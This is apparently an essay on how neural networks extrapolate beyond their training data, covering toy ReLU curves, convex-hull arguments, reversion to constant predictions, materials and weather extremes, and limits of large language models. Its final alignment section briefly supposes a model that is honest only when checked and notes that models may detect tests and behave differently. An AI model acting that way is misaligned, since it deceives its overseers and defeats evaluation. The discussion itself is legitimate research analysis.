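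Let u = x² + y². The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, which is 61% of one period of the sine. The queries cover u from 4.84 to 16. If we know the target repeats every 2π in u, we can shift each query's u back by whole periods and check whether it lands in the training range. It does for radii from about 2.70 to 3.34 and from 3.68 to 4, which contain 56.3% of the queries. The training data then provide the answers for these queries but not for the other 43.7%.

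A search over formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the settled queries. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the open ones. Always predicting zero would never be off by more than 1. The disagreement among the networks was only about a quarter of the ensemble's error in both groups.

The warning signals also tended to be stronger for the settled queries, when they should have been weaker. On average, these queries were farther from the training data (1.16 compared with 0.82) and caused more disagreement (0.78 compared with 0.57). If we drew one query at random from each group, the settled one would be farther from the data 69% of the time and cause more disagreement 67% of the time. The data can determine the answer even for a distant input, provided we know the rule.

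The proviso matters here because the training data cover less than a full period, so they can't show that the target repeats. The formula search could still arrive at a periodic formula because its list of operations included the sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula with no explicit warning. The only sign of the mistake was a training error far above the noise level, and this test had essentially no noise. With noisy measurements, a wrong formula would be harder to recognise.

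The 56.3% also assumes a person who is sure of the wave's period but not of its shape. That combination is odd, because a person who doubts the recovered formula has little reason to believe in the period either. If they trust the formula, they can answer every query, including the 43.7% that count as open.

The test shows that neither distance nor disagreement measures whether a question can be answered. For a toy curve with an unknown target, a range check reliably identifies extrapolation, but finding the size of the error requires measuring a few points outside the range.

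## Whether toy results hold for networks with many inputs

With a single input, a prediction is extrapolation if the input lies outside the range of the training data. An image network may have thousands of inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. Under the usual extension of this range check to many inputs, almost every new image counts as extrapolation, including many that networks classify correctly.

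### The convex hull

The convex hull of a training set consists of all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With one input, the hull is the range of the training points, and with two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point is inside the hull only if it lies within the training range along every direction, including diagonals.

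Requiring a new input to lie in the convex hull of the training data is much stricter than requiring each of its values to lie within the training range. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. If those values were independent, a new image would have an 88% chance of lying within the training range for all of them, but practically no chance of lying in the hull.

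Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball, and take it to mean that interpolation in d dimensions needs about 2^(d/2)/d training points, or about 10¹³ for d = 100.

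The number of training points required is actually far higher. The theorem's threshold is roughly the number of points at which at least one falls inside the hull of the others, which is much more likely than a particular new point falling inside. A new point can be inside only if some training point lies at least as far out in its direction. With N training points, the probability that it is inside is therefore less than N divided by the number of ways to choose d/2 items from d. For d = 100 that number is about 10²⁹, so even 10¹³ training points leave a chance below 10⁻¹⁶. The error therefore makes their case look weaker than it is.

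Real images don't escape this problem just because a few numbers could describe the patterns they follow. A single angle describes each point on a circle, for example, but a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the training points. Balestriero and colleagues tested a one-dimensional path winding through d dimensions, and the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with d. That amount stopped growing only when the points lay in a flat subspace of fixed dimension.

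They also looked at learned features, the values a trained network computes from an image. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The table shows how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
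|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

### How far outside?

Testing whether a point lies outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't measure how far outside it is. For example, if 100 training points are evenly spaced on a circle, every other point on the circle is outside the polygon they form, but by no more than 0.0005 of the radius.

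*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the convex hull of the training images, the farthest by about 3,500 units. For comparison, the two most distant training images were 13,621 units apart, and the average pair was 4,838 units apart. The test images were also outside the training images' hull in a trained network's 64-dimensional feature space.

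For a toy interval from −3 to 3, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is roughly comparable to a test at about x = 4.5, whether its distance is taken as a fraction of the largest distance or of the average distance. A ReLU network that follows the tangent of x² from x = 3 is only 11% too low at x = 4.5, but 56% too low at x = 12. So the farthest test image corresponds to a mild toy test, and most test images to a milder one.

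Yousefzadeh nevertheless argues that the distance from a test image to the hull matters. Moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object in it. He distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as showing a handwritten digit to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. He admits that the exact boundary between the two is hard to draw, since changing the background behind a cat can move an image far in pixel space.

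Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied most directly to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the 128 values in a trained network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original classification accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

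Part of this result follows from the compression itself, because points fall inside a hull far more easily in four dimensions than in 128. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can create false interpolation. When they used common methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, some corners landed inside the hull of the others, although none do in the original space. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check guards against losing information the classifier needs, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can still move a point into or out of the hull.

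He also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted a correct answer better than hull membership did. He could compare the two because, with the images compressed to 16 dimensions, about half the test images were inside the hull. An image far from all the training images was more likely to be misclassified even if it was inside the hull, and one just outside the hull but close to a training image was usually classified correctly.

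*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation along the lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie. Reporting how far a test input is from the training data, and in which representation, is therefore more informative than calling it inside or outside.

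### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Toy ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, however, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks with many inputs tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises training loss when the input is ignored.

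This constant depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average of the training targets. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, where the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The constant is then the mean and standard deviation of all the training targets.

The networks were trained on eight datasets and tested on shifted versions of the data, including noisy photographs, sketches, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. The image networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The network used for the reviews was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

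They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The classifier's average confidence gives a score from 0.5, when the two sets are indistinguishable, to 1. They also measured how far each network's predictions were from the constant. This distance tended to fall as the score rose for all three losses. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread increased, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero.

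The evidence for transformers is more limited than for convolutional networks. It comes from the review dataset alone, where Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the predictions closer to the constant even without reversion. The results are also averages over whole datasets, so networks could still make confident errors on individual inputs.

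Kang and colleagues point out two limits of their measurements. First, a test set containing only one kind of training image gets a high unfamiliarity score, even though the network should do well on it. Second, distances to the constant can be compared only between datasets with similar proportions of each label.

### Why predictions revert

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds biases. Kang and colleagues propose that training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the features of the training data lie. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. If every layer passed on 70% as much as it does for training data, the signal after four layers would be 24% as strong as it is for training data. The biases, which don't depend on the input, come to dominate the output.

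They checked each step on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

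*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests why the biases hold this value. Networks learn the average output before they learn how outputs depend on inputs, and the bias terms drive this early stage.

The theory covers the simpler case of a deep ReLU network without hidden biases, trained to separate two classes. Gradient descent with very small steps pushes the weight matrices of deep, wide networks towards rank one, so each matrix responds to essentially one direction. Kang and colleagues prove that if the features at any layer have almost no component along that direction, the final output is small. For a network whose only bias is at the output, they also prove that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary.

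These theorems don't fully explain the experiments. The first covers the case where unfamiliar inputs miss the preferred direction, but it is a hypothesis that they do. The second gives the bias only up to a factor, and connects it to the optimal constant solution only if the points near the boundary have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### When predictions don't revert

Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. The predictions moved away from the constant, and the internal signal grew instead of shrinking. The method that creates these images searches for changes that strongly affect the output, so it probably finds inputs that line up well with the weights.

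A second exception arose without an adversary, in a network trained to estimate age from photographs. The network reverted toward the constant when the faces were blurred, but moved further from it when they were covered in speckled noise. As the noise increased, the internal signal grew and the predicted ages rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. If so, unfamiliar inputs can produce a strong signal whenever they contain a feature the network uses.

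Where reversion does occur, the choice of loss can make it useful. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class scores −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts rewards and reverts to these averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

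### Runaway lines and constant predictions

Rocha and colleagues attribute the two behaviours to differences in setting. They note that class probabilities cannot grow without limit, that normalisation layers bound internal values, and that unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs can leave little more than the biases to determine the output.

Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the third reason matters most. Their squared-error networks had unbounded outputs and still reverted. In their tests on digits and photographs, the internal signal shrank similarly in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation. Bounded outputs don't guarantee reversion either, since a ReLU classifier's confidence can approach 100% far from the data.

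Toy tests and image tests differ mainly in how the input becomes unfamiliar. In a toy test, x grows without limit, whereas in the image tests the pattern of pixels changes while each pixel stays within a fixed range.

| | Toy regression | Image tests |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | one number grows without limit | the pattern changes within a fixed range |
| Signal in later layers (ReLU) | usually grows with distance | usually shrinks |
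| Output | any number | probabilities, rewards, or a mean and spread |
| Normalisation | usually none | often present, but not needed |
| Usual prediction | straight line | near the optimal constant solution |

The same network can do both. Take two inputs, and suppose that in the training data x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 while x₂ is always close to zero. The network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 + 5 max(0, x₁) − 5 max(0, −x₁)

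ignores x₂, and its average output on these data is 3. The unfamiliar input (0.1, 1) gives 3.5, close to the average. Multiplying that input by 100 gives (10, 100), and the output rises to 53. Without biases this holds for a ReLU network of any depth: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A shift that weakens the signal tenfold can therefore look like reversion until someone scales the input up.

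An experimenter could test this account on an image network that predicts a number by adding noise while keeping the pixels in range, and separately multiplying the pixel values by 2, 10 and 100. If the account is right, the noise should usually bring the prediction closer to the training average. In a network without normalisation, the prediction should eventually follow a straight line as the multiplier grows.

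A network's predictions can also level off without returning to the average of its training targets. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off far above that average, which was 3. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* proves that predictions stay bounded, but bounded predictions can still be far from the training average.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use a related loss of confidence to detect harmful shifts. Their method is designed for prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic datasets and then make predictions for a new table of data without further training. It briefly retrains the last part of such a network to disagree with its own predictions on new inputs while staying correct on familiar ones. They argue that these two goals conflict less when the new inputs are shifted, because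 the network is less certain about them. Their theorem covers only severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although direct measurements supported the mechanism on nine of them. Lower confidence is consistent with reversion but doesn't establish it, since a network can become less certain without its predictions approaching the class frequencies in the training data.

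### Materials and molecules

Scientists searching for new materials often want property values higher or lower than any in the training data. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, distinguish predicting such values from extrapolating to new kinds of material. They argue that tests on new kinds of material are often really interpolation, because the test materials resemble the training data in the features that the model uses. With one input and a rising curve, the output is outside the training range exactly when the input is, but with many inputs, a material can resemble the training data and still have a property value outside the training range.

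Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, tested both kinds by predicting the formation energy, a measure of stability, of 9,024 layered compounds. They compared a graph network trained end to end with a simple regression on the features of three pretrained graph networks with fixed weights. The table gives root mean squared errors in electronvolts per atom.

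| Test compounds | End-to-end network | Fixed features and simple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| New host structures | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.378 | 0.205 |
| New structures and energies | 0.308 | 0.199 |

The end-to-end network's error was six times as large on energies outside the training range as on a random selection. Its predictions stayed close to that range, which ran from −1.7 to 0.1, so they didn't continue far beyond it in a straight line. They didn't revert to the average either, since a constant prediction can't have an R² above zero and the network's was 0.914. That R² is less impressive than it looks, because the test compounds lay on both sides of the training range. A model that only separated the two groups, predicting −1.7 for one and 0.1 for the other, would already explain much of the variation.

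Sugiura and Mizoguchi blame end-to-end training, which they say ties the learned features to the range of training values. Their main comparison is between features from three networks and a single network, so fixed features may not explain the whole gain. The method had trouble with compounds whose elements were rare in the training data, and with graphite compounds, whose bonding is unusual in materials databases.

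Segal and colleagues held out the top 5% of values for each material property and found that standard models rarely predicted anything above the training range. Their method predicts a new material's value from a known material and the difference between the two. It picks the known material so that this difference resembles one between two training materials.

On one dataset of bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, this method cut the average error from 57.8 gigapascals for the best standard model to 45.8. About 60% of the materials it ranked highest belonged in that group, compared with 22% for the best standard model. The gains were uneven, and on two of the four molecular properties, no method got more than 7% of its top candidates right.

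Ridge regression, a linear method whose output can grow without limit, had an error of 151 gigapascals on the same bulk-modulus data, far worse than the neural networks, so an unbounded output wasn't enough by itself. A linear continuation helps only if the property changes roughly linearly with the features.

### When the test selects extreme outcomes

Choosing test cases by the value of the property being predicted can make even an ideal model look unable to extrapolate. Suppose the inputs determine half of the property's variance, and the rest is noise or missing information. If both parts are normally distributed, the top 5% of values average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The best possible predictions for those cases average only 1.03, which is below the 1.64 needed to enter the top 5%. Better extrapolation can't remove this shortfall, because it comes from the part of the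 property that the inputs don't determine.

This matters for Segal and colleagues' tests on solids, where the models received only a material's chemical composition, not its crystal structure. It matters less for Sugiura and Mizoguchi, whose networks received the full structure and predicted a computed energy.

The most detailed argument over this problem is in weather forecasting. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a study in which three neural forecasting models mostly beat HRES, a leading physics-based forecast, when scored on all cases. But HRES was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The study attributed this to the networks' limited ability to extrapolate.

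Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that the networks produce a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which must fall short on cases selected for being extreme. A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in the world in the network's training data. They tested four neural systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and counted false alarms as well as missed records. For heat records two days ahead, these systems scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble. But when they checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather, three of the four systems generally lost their advantage at the record threshold.

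*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) similarly finds that the single-forecast models contain about as much information as HRES, and that rankings differ mainly because each score penalises different systematic errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that for heat records, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. A test restricted to heat records favours a forecast that tends to predict higher temperatures on those days.

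Removing extreme examples from the training data is a more direct test of extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a study in which a weather network trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Selection alone therefore probably doesn't explain every failure on extremes.

### A checklist for transferring a toy result

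- Identify what makes the test inputs unfamiliar. If one quantity, such as time or size, leaves its training range, the tail formulas are a reasonable starting point. If every value stays in range but the pattern is new, they may say little.
- Compare the size of the signal in the later layers for test and training inputs. A shrinking signal suggests reversion towards the biases, and a growing one suggests a line or a confident error.
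- Look at the output and the normalisation layers. Class probabilities can't run away but can become overconfident, and normalisation bounds only the signals that pass through it.
- Report the distance to the nearest training example, both in the raw inputs and in learned features, and compare it with typical distances between training examples. Hull membership alone says little with more than about 30 inputs.
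- Check that the training data vary in the directions in which the test inputs differ from them.
- Compare the predictions with the optimal constant solution, the nearest training value and a linear continuation. All three can look like "failure to extrapolate" in an average error.
- Ask whether someone chose the test cases by their outcomes. If so, estimate how far short an ideal average prediction would fall.
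- Separate results about architecture from results about training. The theorem that a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line holds along any fixed direction, however many inputs there are. Hanin's theorem that the line passes through the last two training points covers only one input.

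## What toy curves say about the limits of large AI models

People often use toy networks to argue that large language models can never do certain things. The simplest argument starts from a plot of a network that fits a wave closely inside the training interval and misses it outside. According to this argument, more data widens the interval, but some inputs always remain outside it, so models at any scale will be unable to solve problems that require extrapolation.

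A language model has no training interval, so this argument needs another definition of extrapolation. A natural one is invention, where a model produces a technology before any text describing it enters the training data. The argument then gives the testable prediction that no GPT-type model, the family behind ChatGPT, will ever design a transistor from texts written up to 1930. The prediction is bold because much of the physics was already in print. Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, so the rest should be logic and mathematics, and a modern model has far more computing power than the transistor's inventors had in 1947.

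The cutoff date weakens the test a little. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a field-effect device in 1926, and the US patent office granted it in January 1930, so a model trained on patents through 1930 could repeat his idea. Ending the training texts in 1926 would keep Schrödinger's equation and leave out the patent.

One reply to the sceptic is that, by universal approximation, a large enough network can approximate the procedure that people use to extrapolate. The usual objection is that the theorems cover only bounded regions and leave open how the function continues outside them. The reply still holds if the input is a whole dataset plus a query, and the output is the predicted value. For example, the procedure might take seven points on a parabola and the query 6, and return 36. The theorems apply to this procedure as long as it is continuous and the numbers stay within fixed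 limits, so a network can extrapolate beyond the points in one dataset by interpolating between datasets.

The theorems don't establish which procedure is right. A network would have to learn from many datasets which continuations are common, just as someone who has seen many sine waves recognises a new one from part of a period. Defenders of large models think pretraining, the long first stage of training on varied data, teaches this kind of prior knowledge.

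### Predicting functions from examples in the prompt

Researchers can test that idea on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, using in-context learning. The prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) followed by a new input x, and the model predicts the matching y with no change to its weights. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) develops a universal approximation theory for this setting, in which one transformer has to predict from noisy examples for any function in a general class. Such a theory covers what a transformer can do with suitable weights, so researchers need experiments to find out what training produces.

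In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and varied the number and diversity of those functions. As diversity increased, the transformers switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for the entire space of linear functions. Similar transitions occurred in nonlinear regression problems. So a network can learn a prior that covers functions it wasn't trained on, at least within one family.

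Transformers can generalise less well to new inputs than to new functions. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained transformers on lines ax + b for x between 0 and 1, with each coefficient either between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. When they were tested on 1.5x + 1.5 with inputs that gradually moved out of the training interval, their predictions failed outside it. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model mainly recognises sequences similar to those in training. In a second experiment, a transformer trained between 0 and 1 got sharply worse between −1 and 0, where the inputs are no larger in magnitude, so input size can't be the only cause.

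The prompt contains enough information to solve the test, because two exact points determine a line. Adding 1 to every x in the prompt would also have turned the test into a task like the ones the transformer trained on. For inputs between −1 and 0, let u = x + 1. Then u runs from 0 to 1, and 1.5x + 1.5 becomes 1.5u, a line with a = 1.5 and b = 0, both within the training ranges. The transformer in the experiment had no way to rewrite its own input, but a language model that works through a problem in writing does.

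Mixtures of functions are another hard case. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) describes earlier work in which transformers could pick the right function from classes they had trained on, but had trouble with weighted averages of them, such as half a sine plus half a line. Its own experiments train models on some combinations and test them on others, and include a fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model. In the GPT-2 experiments, the numbers enter the network directly as internal values instead of as written digits. This allows precise arithmetic, but makes the task more like a toy regression and less like the way language models normally read numbers.

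### From one pass to many steps

That difference matters because the tail theorems describe a single pass through a fixed network as a raw input number grows without limit, and an ordinary language model has no such input. It reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits from a fixed list, each with a stored vector. Writing 1,000,000 instead of 100 makes the input longer, but all its tokens are familiar. Normalisation layers also rescale the values inside the network. Rocha and colleagues, who are sceptical about extrapolation in large models, acknowledge that a feedforward block receiving normalised values never operates far outside its own training range. Long inputs and unfamiliar combinations of tokens can still cause errors, but the tail slope doesn't predict them.

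A language model also makes a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens already written. The tame-geometry argument that a network can't produce endless waves covers only a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't limit a model that can keep writing for as long as the problem requires.

Writing down intermediate results can also remove small errors. Adding two long numbers by hand repeats one step, adding two digits and a carry, which has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If a network's internal result for 3 + 4 is 7.0001 and it writes the digit 7, the error doesn't reach the next column. A network that gets all 200 cases right can add numbers of any length, provided it also keeps its place in the columns. Keeping its place may be the harder part, and a network that gets short sums right may still lose its place in longer ones.

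### Whether scale can supply exactness

Rocha and colleagues give the more careful argument that the toy results apply to large models. They hold that a system is exactly right outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Any quantity the system computes is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. Every transformer block contains a feedforward network, so the model's output is subject to that network's limits, and scaling up the model only enlarges the fitted part.

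They add that small errors can build up. If each of n steps contributes an error of up to ε and multiplies the error so far by up to L, the total can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.0001, the error after twenty steps can reach 0.002 for L = 1 and 105 for L = 2. Column addition avoids this growth because writing a digit resets the error to zero. Rocha and colleagues would object that rounding a fitted network's output changes its form without making the computation exact. That objection is fair for images, where nobody can check every possible input, but a column of addition has only 200 cases, and someone can check them all.

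An experiment on planetary orbits supports their view of answers that come straight from a network. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news article about a report in *Nature*, describes how the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced a different law of gravity for different systems, each with its own errors. Unlike in the gravity experiment of Xu and colleagues, where the designers supplied the force law, this model had to find the law itself and failed to do so.

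However, the criterion has a large exception for fitted networks that search for a formula or program, as long as the formula or program then does the computing. Rocha and colleagues give the example of ∂ILP, which trained on the integers from 0 to 6 and extracted a program that works on integers of any size. They count any search for a program that is then run as symbolic induction, "whatever the search is made of". By that standard, a language model that writes and runs a line of code to square a number extrapolates x² exactly.

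So their limit applies to direct answers, and much less to what a language model can do with a code interpreter. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison of models with the same architecture, trained on the same problems, on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Models that wrote programs did better on precise calculations and on combining several concepts, while those that predicted the answer directly did better on vaguer, perceptual concepts.

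Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a system that becomes exact in more and more domains without a person specifying the structure of each. A language model that writes working programs in many fields comes close to this, since people supplied the programming language only once. They could answer that the exactness lies in the interpreter and not in the network's architecture, but then the criterion would no longer limit what the whole system can do.

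### Models trained only on old texts

Testing the transistor prediction requires a model trained on no modern text, and several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including patents and scientific journals. It proposes testing whether models like this can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but reports no results.

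The models were also tested on programming, which no text from before 1931 could have taught. They saw a few Python functions in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded is generous, because even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and the model produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Scores rose slowly with model size but stayed far below those of models trained on web text, which includes code.

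Michael Hla's model Machina Mirabilis, which uses only data from before 1900, comes closer to a test of discovery. According to 张, Hla gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, and the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. It once generated a statement that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics language without the physical relationships behind it.

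A success would be hard to trust, because modern text gets into collections of old text. Levine and colleagues' model names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event can also come from a modern account of it.

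A failure, however, would be weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The pre-1931 model does worse on standard tests than a model with the same architecture and training computation but modern text, even without the questions that would make no sense in 1930. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may not be enough text to train a much stronger model with a 1930 cutoff.

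Language models get worse on text written after their training period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, cites a 2021 finding by Lazaridou and colleagues that scale alone does not fix this. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since next year's events don't follow from this year's newspapers. That reason doesn't apply to inventing a device when known physics already determines whether it will work.

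### What AI's mathematical results settle

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether models can go beyond their training data, because a new proof can be checked and can't have been leaked in advance. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search, although it also combined ideas already in the literature.

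The disproof counts against the claim that a network can only repeat its training data, because the answer was new, although it drew on published ideas. It also weakens the case for the transistor prediction, which was based on the assumption that GPT-type models would never manage the logic and mathematics needed to derive something new. The prediction itself is still untested, because no strong model has been trained only on texts from before 1930.

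The disproof doesn't contradict the tail theorems. A ReLU network trained on a parabola still continues in a straight line, but a system that contains such networks can write a correct proof about parabolas. The disproof is also compatible with Rocha and colleagues' criterion, because exact rules decide whether a proof is valid, regardless of the network that suggested it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) defends a narrower limit that proofs alone can't refute. Zahavy accepted in January 2026 that generative AI had mastered induction (generalising from many cases) and was quickly mastering deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but argued that it lacked abduction (coming up with premises that would explain a few puzzling observations). The case study is general relativity, which Einstein formulated when there was too little data to find it by statistical generalisation. On Zahavy's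 view, a language model might have derived the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions.

The case study is a good argument against the idea that discovery is only data compression, but it is weaker support for Zahavy's conclusion that language models are structurally incapable of the leap. One historical discovery can't show that no kind of training could produce it. The argument also needs a clearer line between deriving and inventing. Someone who disproves a conjecture keeps the usual axioms of mathematics but may have to think of a new construction. Still, no result so far shows an AI system proposing a new physical theory from a handful of anomalies, so this version of the claim stands for now.

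### What carries over to alignment

An argument from fitted curves also applies to alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. Developers see how a model behaves on finitely many inputs, and many functions that agree on those inputs differ elsewhere. Good behaviour in training is like a close fit between −3 and 3. An engineer can extend the measured line for a spring because she knows Hooke's law, and the force at which it stops applying, from other sources. Developers who have trained a model on everything they could collect may have no such outside knowledge of how it will behave on other inputs.

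In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this argument about real networks. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. The paper concludes that standard tests can't assure us that a network is safe.

They also give a reason why training might favour the wrong solution. In a Bayesian theory of neural networks, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

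nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, unwanted one, but its λ is 10 higher. The unwanted solution wins until n reaches about 9,100. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that this theory prefers, though they consider the theory a useful guide.

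Unless we know nothing about how a model learns, its good behaviour in training makes good behaviour elsewhere more likely, though some people deny this. For example, when a ReLU network closely fits a line, we can infer a lot about its predictions outside the training interval, because theory and experiment have both shown that such networks tend to continue in straight lines. We mostly lack the equivalent knowledge about conduct, and we can get it only by studying models that have conduct to observe.

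Far from the training data, the activation function restricts a toy network's curve to a line or a plateau, but neither shape corresponds to honesty or deceit. A language model that gives honest answers throughout training may have learned to be honest always, or only when someone can check. The same architecture, with the same activation functions, could implement either rule, so the tail formulas can't be used to distinguish them.

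A large model's behaviour outside its training data is also harder to test than a toy network's. If a toy network is trained on values of x up to 3, any larger x lies outside the training data by a known distance. There is no agreed scale for how far a new moral or practical situation lies from a large model's training data. Language models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently because of it, whereas a toy network's output at x = 6 is the same whether or not it is being tested.

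Widening the training interval helps a toy network, and the counterpart for a large model is training on more varied situations. Goddard and colleagues found that more diverse training tasks could move a transformer from a narrow solution to a general one, but their tasks were linear functions, which are very different from ethical decisions. Developers could test the idea more directly by leaving whole kinds of decision out of training, varying the diversity of the rest, and comparing how the resulting models behave on the kinds left out.
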